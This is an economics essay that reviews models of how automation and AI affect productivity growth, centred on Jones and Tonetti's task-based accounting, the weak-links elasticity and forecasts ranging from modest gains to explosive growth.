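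In science, AI may be making each paper harder to judge. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million papers that researchers had posted before peer review, up to June 2024. After scientists began using language models, they posted 36 to 60 per cent more papers, depending on the archive. Complex writing went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in papers written with its help, so editors lost a quick way to spot promising work while receiving more papers. The study doesn't establish that AI caused these changes, and more papers doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge. Scientists who used language models also began citing newer and less famous work, which suggests that AI helps people find existing ideas as well as write more papers.

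Catalini and colleagues argue that the limit comes from human time rather than the size of the knowledge stock, because an economy can't get more value from machine work than people can verify. They also warn against using AI to check AI, since systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors and make people overconfident. If they are right, the software company's automated reviews are worth less than the low reversal rate suggests. Firms would keep selling unchecked work, so only the useful part of output would level off, which is much harder to see in the statistics.

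*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) also produces fast growth that later slows, but it starts from different assumptions. Each discovery connects with all earlier ones, so growth accelerates at first, whereas in Tritsaris's model it slows from the beginning. Growth then slows because resources are limited and so much new knowledge is difficult to process and apply. AI can speed up discovery or reduce whatever inhibits it. The agreement between the two models adds little evidence for a slowdown, since both include a term that produces it.

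### If the fixed inputs start to grow

Tritsaris holds capital, labour and the basic effectiveness of AI constant, and each of these assumptions does more to flatten the path than the lock-in cost does. Suppose that G or the number of researchers keeps growing. The ceiling then keeps rising, and knowledge follows it. In the long run, output grows through knowledge at these rates:

| What grows | Output growth with validation costs | Output growth without them |
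|---|---|---|
| Researchers, by 1% a year | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| AI's effectiveness, by 10% a year | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| AI's effectiveness, doubling every year | 5.7% | 18% |

Validation costs cut long-run growth by about two-thirds, but they don't end it. Tritsaris defends a constant G because AI had not yet had widespread effects on the economy. That was reasonable for 2025 but is a poor assumption for a path that runs for decades.

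Whether capital can grow makes a similar difference. Tritsaris gives the standard equation for investment but keeps capital fixed in his simulations. With σ at 2, machines can make up for a shortage of human work, so output can keep growing through investment alone. As capital per worker rises, firms automate nearly everything and output becomes roughly proportional to capital. On Korinek and Suh's figures, investing a quarter of output would eventually give growth of 2.5 per cent a year, even if knowledge stayed at its ceiling.

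If tasks were weak links and people kept a fixed share of them, growth would level off even if investment added more machines. At Tritsaris's baseline σ, growth levels off only if people build no more machines than they need to replace the old ones.

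## How much of past growth came from automating more tasks?

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Charles Jones points out that growth did not speed up over that time, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet took over one kind of work after another. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that hardly anyone in 1970 would have predicted another half-century of 2 per cent growth if they had known that computing was about to become 100 million times cheaper.

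The trend was not perfectly smooth. Syverson (2026) notes that earlier general purpose technologies, such as the internal combustion engine and the computer, made productivity accelerate. But those accelerations must have faded, or the trend would have bent upwards.

One explanation is that automation never mattered much for growth. Another, which Jones raises, is that growth would have slowed without it. Bloom and colleagues' evidence that ideas are getting harder to find makes the second plausible, but to choose between them we need an estimate of how much past growth came from automation.

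### Steady automation can mean steady growth

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, neither machines nor workers ever get better at a given task. Output per worker grows only because machines take over more tasks. To see why this growth can be steady, write output as

Y = [ (Aₖ·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (Aₗ·L)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Aₖ and Aₗ measure how much each unit of capital and labour counts for in the economy as a whole. If all tasks are alike,

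Aₖ = A·ψₖ·m^(−1/(1−σ)) and Aₗ = A·ψₗ·(1−m)^(−1/(1−σ)).

When machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, Aₗ grows at x/(1−σ). With σ at 0.3 and x at 1.4 per cent, Aₗ grows 2 per cent a year for as long as any human tasks remain. Machines take over fewer tasks each year, but each one is a larger share of what people still do. A constant automation rate therefore gives constant growth in the long run, and growth accelerates only if x rises.

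Capital's share of income is harder to keep steady, because automation raises it when σ is below 1. As m rises, the same capital is spread over more tasks and Aₖ falls, which Jones and Tonetti call "capital depletion". If machines never improve, Aₖ keeps falling until they do nearly all tasks, so Aghion and colleagues get exact balance only at the end of the process.

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) add improvements in machines, which lower capital's share and can offset the rise from automation long before all tasks are automated. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and take over another percentage point each year, so that m, the share of tasks they do, grows by 2 per cent a year. With σ at 0.3, machines then have to improve by 2/0.7, or about 2.9 per cent a year, to keep Aₖ constant. Faster improvement would lower capital's share and slower improvement would raise it.

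Changes in what the economy produces also help to steady the total. Slides from the International Economic Association, IEA (2025), show labour's share falling markedly in American manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade between 1980 and 2020. It fell less in the whole economy because activity shifted towards industries that use a lot of labour. (Acemoglu and Restrepo's new tasks are yet another route to steady growth.)

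### Why the switch itself adds nothing

These models show that automation could have produced steady growth, while Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much it did produce. They split TFP growth into four parts:

TFP growth = growth of A + sₖ·(growth of ψₖ) + sₗ·(growth of ψₗ) + gain from switching tasks.

Here sₖ and sₗ are the income shares of capital and labour. The last part is proportional to the cost of doing the newly automated tasks with workers minus the cost of doing them with machines. Firms that follow the cost rule switch to machines when the two costs are equal, so this part is zero.

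In the farm example, a unit of weeding cost $30 by hand or by machine, so the farm saves nothing when it first switches to the machine. But if machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and wages and machine prices stay the same, weeding by machine is 30 per cent cheaper than weeding by hand after ten years and about half the price after twenty. The farm gains from the switch because productivity rises faster for machines than for workers.

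With the last part at zero, and using the fact that the shares add up to 1, the equation becomes

TFP growth = (growth of A + growth of ψₗ) + sₖ·(growth of ψₖ − growth of ψₗ).

The first bracket is the baseline growth that applies to every task, whether a person or a machine does it. The rest is the extra growth from machines improving faster than people, weighted by capital's share of income.

Automation contributes nothing to growth if we count only the moment a task switches from people to machines, but a lot if we include what the machines add afterwards. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Apple and Google added little in their first year, but new firms account for nearly all growth if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new.

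### What the American data show

According to official statistics, TFP in private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, and the capital share averaged 35 per cent. Jones and Tonetti use output per unit of labour and labour's share of income to calculate that Aₗ grew by 2.3 per cent a year. Aₖ must then have shrunk by 1.0 per cent a year, since 0.65 × 2.3 − 0.35 × 1.0 is about 1.2.

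Capital became less productive over seven decades even though machines improved. Alwyn Young found the same pattern in 2025 with a different measure of output, and capital depletion can explain it.

Estimating how much of the growth in Aₗ came from workers concentrating on fewer tasks requires two more inputs. One is the automation rate, x, which Jones and Tonetti put at 1.7 per cent a year. The other is an assumption that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that remain. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Evolution prepared people for walking and seeing but not for arithmetic. When tasks are weak links, work that people do slowly absorbs a lot of labour, so the tasks that suit machines best should also use a lot of it.

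Concentration then added at least x/(1−σ), or 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 points a year, to the growth of Aₗ. That leaves at most 2.3 − 2.4 = −0.1 per cent a year for the baseline, so machines must account for all of the 1.2 per cent. Dividing this by capital's share shows that machines improved faster than people by at least 3.6 points a year.

These figures also illustrate the equal-cost result. If the bounds are exact, depletion lowered Aₖ by about 4.5 points a year, while concentration raised Aₗ by 2.4 points. Weighted by income shares, each effect amounts to about 1.6 points of TFP growth, so they cancel. Depletion of that size also explains why measured Aₖ fell by 1.0 per cent a year even though machines improved by about 3.5 per cent a year.

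### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines had kept improving at the same pace but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth would not have happened. TFP in 2023 would have been about 12 per cent above its 1950 level, instead of 2.4 times that level.

Growth would have faded because of weak links. Machines would have become very good at the third of tasks they already did in 1950, making that work so cheap that hardly any income went to it. In the calculation, capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42 per cent, so further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to growth.

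For a single industry, too small to affect wages in the whole economy, the formula is simple:

frozen sₖ/(1−sₖ) = actual sₖ/(1−sₖ) × e^(−x·t/average sₖ).

In agriculture, x was 2.0 per cent over 71 years and capital's average share was 57 per cent, so the exponent is about −2.5. This exponent lowers capital's share in 2021 from 66 per cent to about 13 per cent. σ does not appear in the formula and affects the estimate of lost growth only through the speed at which machines improved.

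On this account, automation did much to keep growth near 2 per cent. The weakest assumption is that machines would have improved just as fast if they could not have been put to new uses. Jones and Tonetti accept that research would probably have shifted. Inventors might have built fewer machines and worked harder on making people more productive. The 87 per cent figure measures how much growth depended on automation with everything else unchanged, so an actual ban on automation might have reduced growth by less.

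### Farms, computers and software

All growth figures in the table are per year. The baseline figures are upper bounds, and the last two columns are lower bounds.

| | Automation rate (x) | TFP growth | Baseline | Machines' lead over people | TFP growth lost if automation stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.7% | 1.2% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 3.2 points | 28% |
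| Computers, from 1987 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 9.0% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 2.4% | 1.7% | −0.5% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade, from 1987 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.8 points | 50% |

Computer making had the fastest automation but the smallest share of growth lost, at 20 per cent. Most of its progress falls in the baseline, which includes product improvements such as better chip designs, which add value whether people or robots assemble the computer. Even so, the 20 per cent comes to 2.5 percentage points a year, twice the total TFP growth of private business.

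Farming also has a large baseline, which should include things like better seeds. Capital's share in farming is so high that it takes longer to shrink, and machines' lead over people is the smallest in the table.

The results for software are less clear. Its automation rate rose substantially over the period, but its TFP grew only slightly faster than that of car making or shops. The estimate of lost growth is also very sensitive to σ. It is 25 per cent when σ is 0.1 and 95 per cent when σ is 0.5.

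The first two rows cover more than 70 years and the others only 30. Lost growth builds up as capital's share shrinks, so an earlier freeze leads to a larger loss. This is the main reason the figure for private business as a whole is so much higher than those for the industries.

### How strong are the weak links?

Most studies estimate how easily capital replaces labour in an industry or the whole economy, which gives only an upper limit for σ. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 by Young, along with a review of many studies by Gechert and colleagues. Their January draft cited that review for typical estimates of around 0.5 and used σ = 0.5. Their March draft cites a mean of 0.3 from the same review and uses 0.3. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026), which apparently discusses a later draft, gives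 the value as 0.2.

The upper limit makes a σ above 1 unlikely, but it is not precise enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.5. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has fallen to 3.0 per cent since 2000. The fall also makes a σ above 1 unlikely, and the earlier rise fits a low σ if firms were then putting computers to many new uses. The figures date from 2024, too early to include most of the spending on AI hardware. That spending may push the share up again, but this would not be evidence against a low σ.

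The growth accounting also limits σ. For baseline growth to be zero or higher, x/(1−σ) can't exceed the growth of Aₗ. If x is 1.7 per cent, σ must therefore be about 0.26 or less. In the January draft, a σ of 0.75 implies that the baseline fell by at least 4.3 per cent a year. Over seven decades, people and general productivity together would have lost more than 95 per cent of their effectiveness. But this is evidence about σ only if the automation rate is right.

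### A language model as historian

Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. They then averaged over the tasks. They describe this step as "heroic", and in January they called it the weakest link in their results.

| Private business | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
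|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital's share of income | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

The printed instructions show some of the problems. The instructions for motor vehicles tell the model to consider what fraction of *farms* had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agriculture version. They also limit the list to tasks that existed in 1950. If people do much of the work that has appeared since then, the list overstates how quickly human work has shrunk. Jones and Tonetti would reply that this work is new procedures for old tasks, but the model still had to determine what counted as the same task.

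*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the slides for the January draft, lists Google's Gemini as a check on ChatGPT but gives no separate figures for it. Agreement between the two would be only mildly reassuring, since both models were trained on much the same books and articles. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its error. Repetition would show how much the answers vary, but wouldn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

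The results for private business depend heavily on this estimate:

| σ | Automation rate (x) | Baseline, at most | Machines' lead, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| 0.5 | Half as fast | 0.7% | 1.2 points | 45% |
| 0.3 | Half as fast | 1.1% | 0.1 points | About 3% |

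The row with σ at 0.5 and half the automation rate comes from the January draft. The March draft has no figure for lost growth at half the rate. A lead of 0.1 points would give the 3 per cent in the last row even if capital's share fell to zero at once.

A moderate error in measuring the share of tasks done by machines is enough to halve the automation rate. The rate would be half as high if machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 64 per cent, rather than 81 per cent, in 2023. It is hard to be confident that any person or machine could tell 64 from 81 per cent for the whole of American business. The assumption about expensive tasks matters just as much, because if newly automated tasks used half as much labour as the average human task, the effect on the estimates would be the same as halving x.

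These are lower bounds, so the last row means only that the data would no longer rule out an almost-zero contribution from automation.

#### How can automation explain more than all of growth?

With σ at 0.5, stopping automation in 1950 removes 134 per cent of TFP growth, so TFP would have fallen by about 0.4 per cent a year. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year, with about 2.1 points from machines becoming more productive relative to people and −0.9 points from everything else. Without further automation, most of the 2.1 points disappears but the −0.9 remains, which is why the loss exceeds 100 per cent.

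Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may have become worse at some tasks, or that the economy may have allocated resources less well. But a loss of nearly 1 per cent a year over seven decades is hard to believe, so one of the inputs is probably wrong. Lowering σ to 0.3 nearly eliminates the loss, and automation still accounts for most of growth. A lower automation rate would also eliminate the loss, but automation could then account for much less of growth.

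It may be easier to judge the baseline directly. Machines' lead over people is (1.2 − baseline)/0.35, whatever the values of σ and x. A baseline of zero gives a lead of 3.4 points a year, and a baseline of 0.5 per cent gives a lead of 2.0. Part of the case for a low baseline is strong. Official TFP figures already exclude the gains from more schooling, and Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates, working without a computer, are much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than graduates were in 1950.

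But the baseline also includes A, which covers better products, new varieties and better use of resources. The 87 per cent figure is right only if all of these together added nothing to growth in 73 years, or if something else cancelled them out. This seems the most doubtful part of the result, though with a baseline of 0.4 per cent, as in the row for σ = 0.1, more than half of growth still depends on automation. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), notes on a talk by Jones and Tonetti, summed up the answer as "around half", which is probably a better figure to remember than 87 per cent.

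The smoothness assumption matters less. If technology limits which tasks can be automated, as in Korinek and Suh's model, some of the growth that Jones and Tonetti attribute to improving machines would come from switching tasks from people to machines. Machines' lead over people would be smaller than 3.6 points, but automation as a whole would be no less important.

### Evidence from outside the accounting

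Other work supports parts of this account, but none of it confirms the total. Benjamin Jones and Liu estimated the share of tasks automated from industry data, without a language model, by assuming that productivity growth came only from automation and better machines. They found that in manufacturing, the average productivity of machines in their tasks had grown little since 1960, which is hard to reconcile with a lead of several points a year. The two findings may be partly compatible, because the average over all automated tasks can stay flat if automation keeps extending to tasks that machines do less well. Still, the disagreement shows how much the results depend on the assumptions used to separate the effects of automation from those of better machines.

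The model-based estimate that Restrepo cites is also much lower, with automation raising American wages by about 6 per cent since 1980, or less than 0.2 per cent a year. The estimates differ partly because this one includes only the saving from moving a task to capital, whereas Jones and Tonetti also count decades of later improvement in the machines.

Liu, Schmidt and Seegmiller (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, measured occupations' exposure to new technology over almost two centuries and compared it with census data on employment. Technological progress in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for occupations that need more education and pay higher wages. This confirms that technology changed who does what on a large scale, but it doesn't measure the effect on output. It also raises a doubt about the assumption that machines take over expensive tasks first, because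 demand moved away from lower-paid occupations. However, a task can still be expensive if it takes many hours of low-paid work, as threshing once did, and a model with a single wage can't distinguish such a task from one that is expensive because its workers are highly paid.

Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, so they include almost no current AI, as Bayesian Investor points out. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, find that American labour productivity has risen notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, and that a few industries account for most of the gain. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but AI use explains little of the change in how much each industry contributes to total productivity growth.

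## Will AI make growth accelerate, and what could slow it again?

Earlier automation did not speed up growth. AI can do so only if it helps with the tasks that hold output back, because even doing the other tasks perfectly would add little.

Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for how little. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now earn a share s of all income, and the output of every other task stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

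(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

This follows from the task aggregator. When σ is below 1, the output of each task enters the sum with a negative power, so tasks with infinite output drop out of it. Only the remaining 1−s is left, and undoing the power gives the formula. For several values of s and σ, it gives these increases in output:

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
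|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all work done by people (s = one third) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all income (s = 50%) | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate for all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They give a gain of 18 per cent for σ = 0.3, but their formula gives 19. In a later article, according to Conversable Economist, Jones assumes that cognitive labour is half of all inputs and also gets a gain of 19 per cent, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

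The software row covers only the work that software does today. It leaves out the jobs that better software could take over from workers, which are the main reason people expect AI to matter.

The cognitive row also understates the gain, because the formula treats displaced workers as idle. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by 48 per cent instead of 19. Similarly, Benjamin Jones's formula for research has a larger exponent because the laboratories in his model shift the money they save to other tasks. Even 48 per cent is a modest gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy. Spread over 20 years, it would add about 2 percentage points a year to growth, and then the extra growth would stop.

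### One loop for goods and ideas

Lasting acceleration therefore requires machines to keep taking over new tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's forward model, this happens because output pays for research and research improves machines. Each year people invest 20 per cent of output in capital, spend a small constant share on research and consume the rest. Research spending, R, replaces the number of researchers in the knowledge equation:

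new ideas per year = c · R^λ · Q^φ, with λ = 1 and φ = −2.

Because R is made up of ordinary output, automating a task in goods production also automates it in research, so the two share a single automation frontier.

New ideas make machines and people more productive, but at different speeds:

ψₖ(i) = Q^εₖ · f(i) and ψₗ = Q^εₗ.

Here f(i) describes how well task i suits machines, and εₖ and εₗ are the percentage gains in machines' and people's productivity when knowledge grows by 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti set εₗ at 0.5 because they assume people get only 0.5 per cent better at a given task each year. They say they chose this number by introspection, to fit the slow baseline growth in their accounting.

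They calibrate εₖ in two ways. In "A.I. as a continuation of historical patterns", εₖ is 4.13, which matches the 3.6-point lead of machines over people in private business since 1950. In "A.I. as a break with the past", it is 9.96, which makes machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

#### How strong is the feedback?

If output rises by 1 per cent, research spending also rises by 1 per cent, but because ideas get harder to find, knowledge eventually rises by only a third of a per cent. In the private-business calibration, that extra knowledge makes machines 1.4 per cent more productive and people 0.2 per cent more productive. Once investment and automation have responded, output per person is 0.95 per cent higher, so the feedback loop produces a slightly smaller rise than the 1 per cent that started it.

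The general formula for this feedback strength, F, is

F = λ/(1−φ) · [ εₗ + εₖ · sₖ/(1−sₖ) ],

where sₖ is capital's long-run share of income, about 36 per cent. It applies to an economy where the share of tasks left to people shrinks forever without reaching zero. If F is below 1, each trip round the loop adds less than the one before, and growth settles at F·n/(1−F), where n is population growth. With n at 1 per cent and F at 0.95, output per person would eventually grow by 19 per cent a year. If F is above 1, each trip adds more than the last, and income becomes infinite in finite time. The computer calibration has an F of 2.06.

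The difference between 0.95 and 1 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. F reaches 1 if capital's long-run share is 38 per cent rather than 36, and the actual share in 2023 was 42. It also passes 1 if φ is −1.8 instead of −2. (The March draft even prints a parameter value that would put F at about 1.1. The next number in the same row of its table gives 0.95, so the two are probably in the wrong order.)

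The automation rate matters more. Jones and Tonetti show that F is roughly

( growth of ψₗ + x/(1−σ) ) ÷ growth of output.

With x at 1.7 per cent and output growing by 3 per cent, this gives an F of about 1. A moderate error in ChatGPT's history of automation could mean that machines have been taking over tasks only half as fast as estimated. F would then fall to about 0.6 and long-run growth to 1.3 per cent, and the model would predict no acceleration.

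### Slow acceleration, or infinite income by 2060

The simulations start in 2020. The table shows the March 2026 results for the case in which the share of tasks left to people never quite reaches zero. It compares income per person with what it would be if growth stayed at 2 per cent.

| | Growth, private-business calibration | Income compared with trend | Growth, computer calibration | Income compared with trend |
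|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.0% | 1 | 4.2% | 1 |
| 2030 | – | – | 6.1% | 1.4 times |
| 2040 | 2.2% | 1.03 times | 9.6% | 2.4 times |
| 2050 | – | – | – | 7.4 times |
| 2060 | 2.5% | 1.13 times | Infinite income by about this date | – |
| 2080 | 2.9% | 1.35 times | – | – |

What happens after that depends on the last few tasks:

| | Private-business calibration | Computer calibration | Capital's share of income |
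|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks always need people | Growth rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5% | Growth rises much faster, then falls towards 0.5% | Falls to zero |
| Human share shrinks forever | Growth rises slowly towards 19% | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 | Stays near 36% |
| Machines take over every task | Growth explodes after a long delay | Income becomes infinite before 2060 | Rises to 100% |

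Growth falls in the top row because machines eventually produce so much in their own tasks that only the human tasks limit output. From then on, the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at those tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. They suggest these tasks might include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

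Growth would be slow by then, but people would be very rich. If the tasks that always need people account for 5 per cent of income today, unlimited output in all other tasks would multiply total output by 3.6. Once all the other workers had also moved into the tasks that need people, total output would be about 40 times today's.

In the private-business calibration, the three cases look the same for about 75 years. They differ only in the last few per cent of tasks, and people still did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. If that share fell by 1.7 per cent a year, it would take more than a century to reach 3 per cent, though automation speeds up in the model, so it takes less time. If this calibration is right, no one alive today will be able to tell from growth rates or capital's share of income which case they live in.

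Even strong feedback takes time to produce an explosion. When F is above 1, income becomes infinite after roughly 1/((F−1)·g) years, where g is initial growth. This formula gives 23 years for the computer calibration, but the full simulation takes about 40 because the remaining human tasks limit output.

The forecasts have changed little between drafts. In Jones and Tonetti's January version, which had a σ of 0.5 and no computer calibration, output was 4 per cent above trend in 2040 and 19 per cent above it in 2060. Slides Jones presented in May show gains of 4 and 15 per cent, with growth reaching 13 per cent in 2040 in the computer calibration. But F was above 1 in January and below it in March. The conclusion about whether growth ever explodes is therefore much less robust than the forecast for the next 40 years. The forecast is stable partly because each version has to reproduce the same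 history of slow growth.

### Is the past a good guide to AI?

Critics attack that reliance on history. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the January draft as a study of past automation but doubts that it will change any AI optimist's mind. Forty or more years of data can show what happens if the old pattern continues, but not whether the last three to five years have changed it.

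Coey suggests several ways to update the model. In the model, a new idea improves machines in every task by the same percentage, but in reality companies aim research at the tasks that hold production back, because improving those pays best. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves tractors. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and it might make people better at the tasks they still do instead of replacing them.

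Raising φ from −2 to −1 increases F from 0.95 to 1.4. If AI helped people improve at their own tasks by 1 per cent a year instead of 0.5, F would be about 1.1. Neither change would bring an explosion soon. With an F of 1.4 and growth starting at 2 per cent, the rough formula still puts it more than a century away.

The point about aiming research at bottlenecks seems weaker. Inventors between 1950 and 2023 had the same incentive, and the calibration already includes whatever they achieved. The point about self-improvement is harder to answer from history. Davidson and colleagues' model includes the separate loop for AI that Coey asks for, and growth in it can explode within years. Jones and Tonetti's computer calibration, added after the January draft, only partly addresses the point because it assumes faster progress in all machines rather than a separate loop for AI.

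Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. The argument is that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. On this view, once no weak link needs a human, σ hardly matters and the remaining limits will be things like energy. Jones's example of a slow last step is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Bayesian Investor replies that AI systems, unlike earlier machines, can transfer what they learn from one task to another.

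If such robots arrive by 2030, slow growth caused by human weak links is no longer a reasonable forecast. But general robots don't guarantee 30 per cent growth. When machines do everything, output grows at the rate of improvement in machines plus the growth rate of capital. If machines improve by 10 per cent a year, capital has to grow by 20 per cent a year for output to grow by 30 per cent. If people invest a fifth of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, each dollar of capital has to produce $1.25 of output a year. In Jones and Tonetti's starting economy, a dollar of capital produces 40 cents. The robots would have to be cheap as well as capable, or people would have to save far more.

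### Estimates for the next few years

For shorter periods, economists can skip the feedback loop and add up the savings directly. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that when gains are small, total productivity rises by the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving in them. By MIT Sloan's account, he expects firms to find AI profitable in about 5 per cent of tasks within ten years. Acemoglu concludes that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.66 per cent over the decade, which implies an average saving of about 13 per cent in those tasks. GDP rises by more, 1.1 to 1.6 per cent according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

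Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) question some of Acemoglu's empirical choices. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel estimate AI will add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, compared with less than 0.1 in Acemoglu's paper. Over ten years that is a gain of about 7 per cent. If AI produced savings of 13 per cent on each task it reached, it would have to reach more than half of all tasks to produce that gain, but a fifth would be enough if the savings were 35 per cent.

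Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objects that Acemoglu leaves out gains from better science because they may not arrive within ten years. If they arrive in years 10 to 15, a ten-year estimate can be literally right and still mislead. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the ten-year figure wrong. Jones and Tonetti do include better science, and in their private-business calibration faster growth has raised income by only 3 per cent after 20 years. (The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Acemoglu compares an economy with AI to one without it, while Jones and Tonetti compare accelerating automation with automation at its usual pace.)

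Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) forecasts that AI's boost to growth will fade. AI would raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, nearly 3 per cent by 2055 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. Once most firms that can use AI have adopted it, growth would return to its old trend, except for a lasting increase of 0.04 percentage points from the expansion of faster-growing industries. The permanent gain is in the level of output, much like the gain from the one-time rise in research efficiency discussed earlier.

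#### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, try to represent such disagreements in a single model. They don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, which run to the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain in those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
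| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Acemoglu's formula gives almost exactly the figures in the TFP row. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of workers' tasks, labour earns 60 per cent of income, and the productivity gain is 0.8 in logarithms. Multiplying the three gives a TFP gain of 14 per cent. These economists therefore use nearly the same theory and disagree mainly about how many tasks AI will reach by 2030 and how much it will save in each. GDP rises by more than TFP because people also build more machines, 56 per cent more in the extreme scenario.

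The Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast of a 1.5 per cent gain by 2035 fits the modest scenario best. Korinek and colleagues list it as comparable to their substantial scenario, but the gain is smaller than even the modest scenario's gain by 2030. GATE's default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 is far above all three scenarios.

The loop from output to ideas contributes almost nothing by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Nearly all of the 15 per cent growth comes from AI taking over office work very quickly.

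Growth like that could not last without robots or many more new ideas. In this model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which account for about 62 per cent of employment and so for roughly 37 per cent of income. Unlimited AI in all of that work would bring a very large but finite gain, making TFP about 2.5 times as high if σ is 0.5 and displaced workers and machines move freely to other tasks.

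The gains are also uneven. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34 per cent higher. Total labour income is almost unchanged, so the owners of capital receive almost all of the increase in GDP. Wages depend heavily on how quickly people can add capital, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9 per cent lower than without AI if capital expands slowly, but 30 per cent higher if people can add as much capital as they want at a constant return.

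Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed their answers into the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 per cent by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures what people expect, which may affect how they vote and save, but it is poor evidence about what AI will do.

### What the figures of 2026 can tell us

American productivity has been growing well, though not at a record pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Over the year to that quarter it grew by 2.4 per cent. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 per cent since 1947.

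These figures are hard to reconcile with the dates in the computer calibration, in which income per person grows by 4.2 per cent a year in 2020 and by more than 5 per cent in 2026. If the whole economy is going to improve like the computer industry, it has not started to do so yet, and the calibration's date for infinite income, around 2060, should be later.

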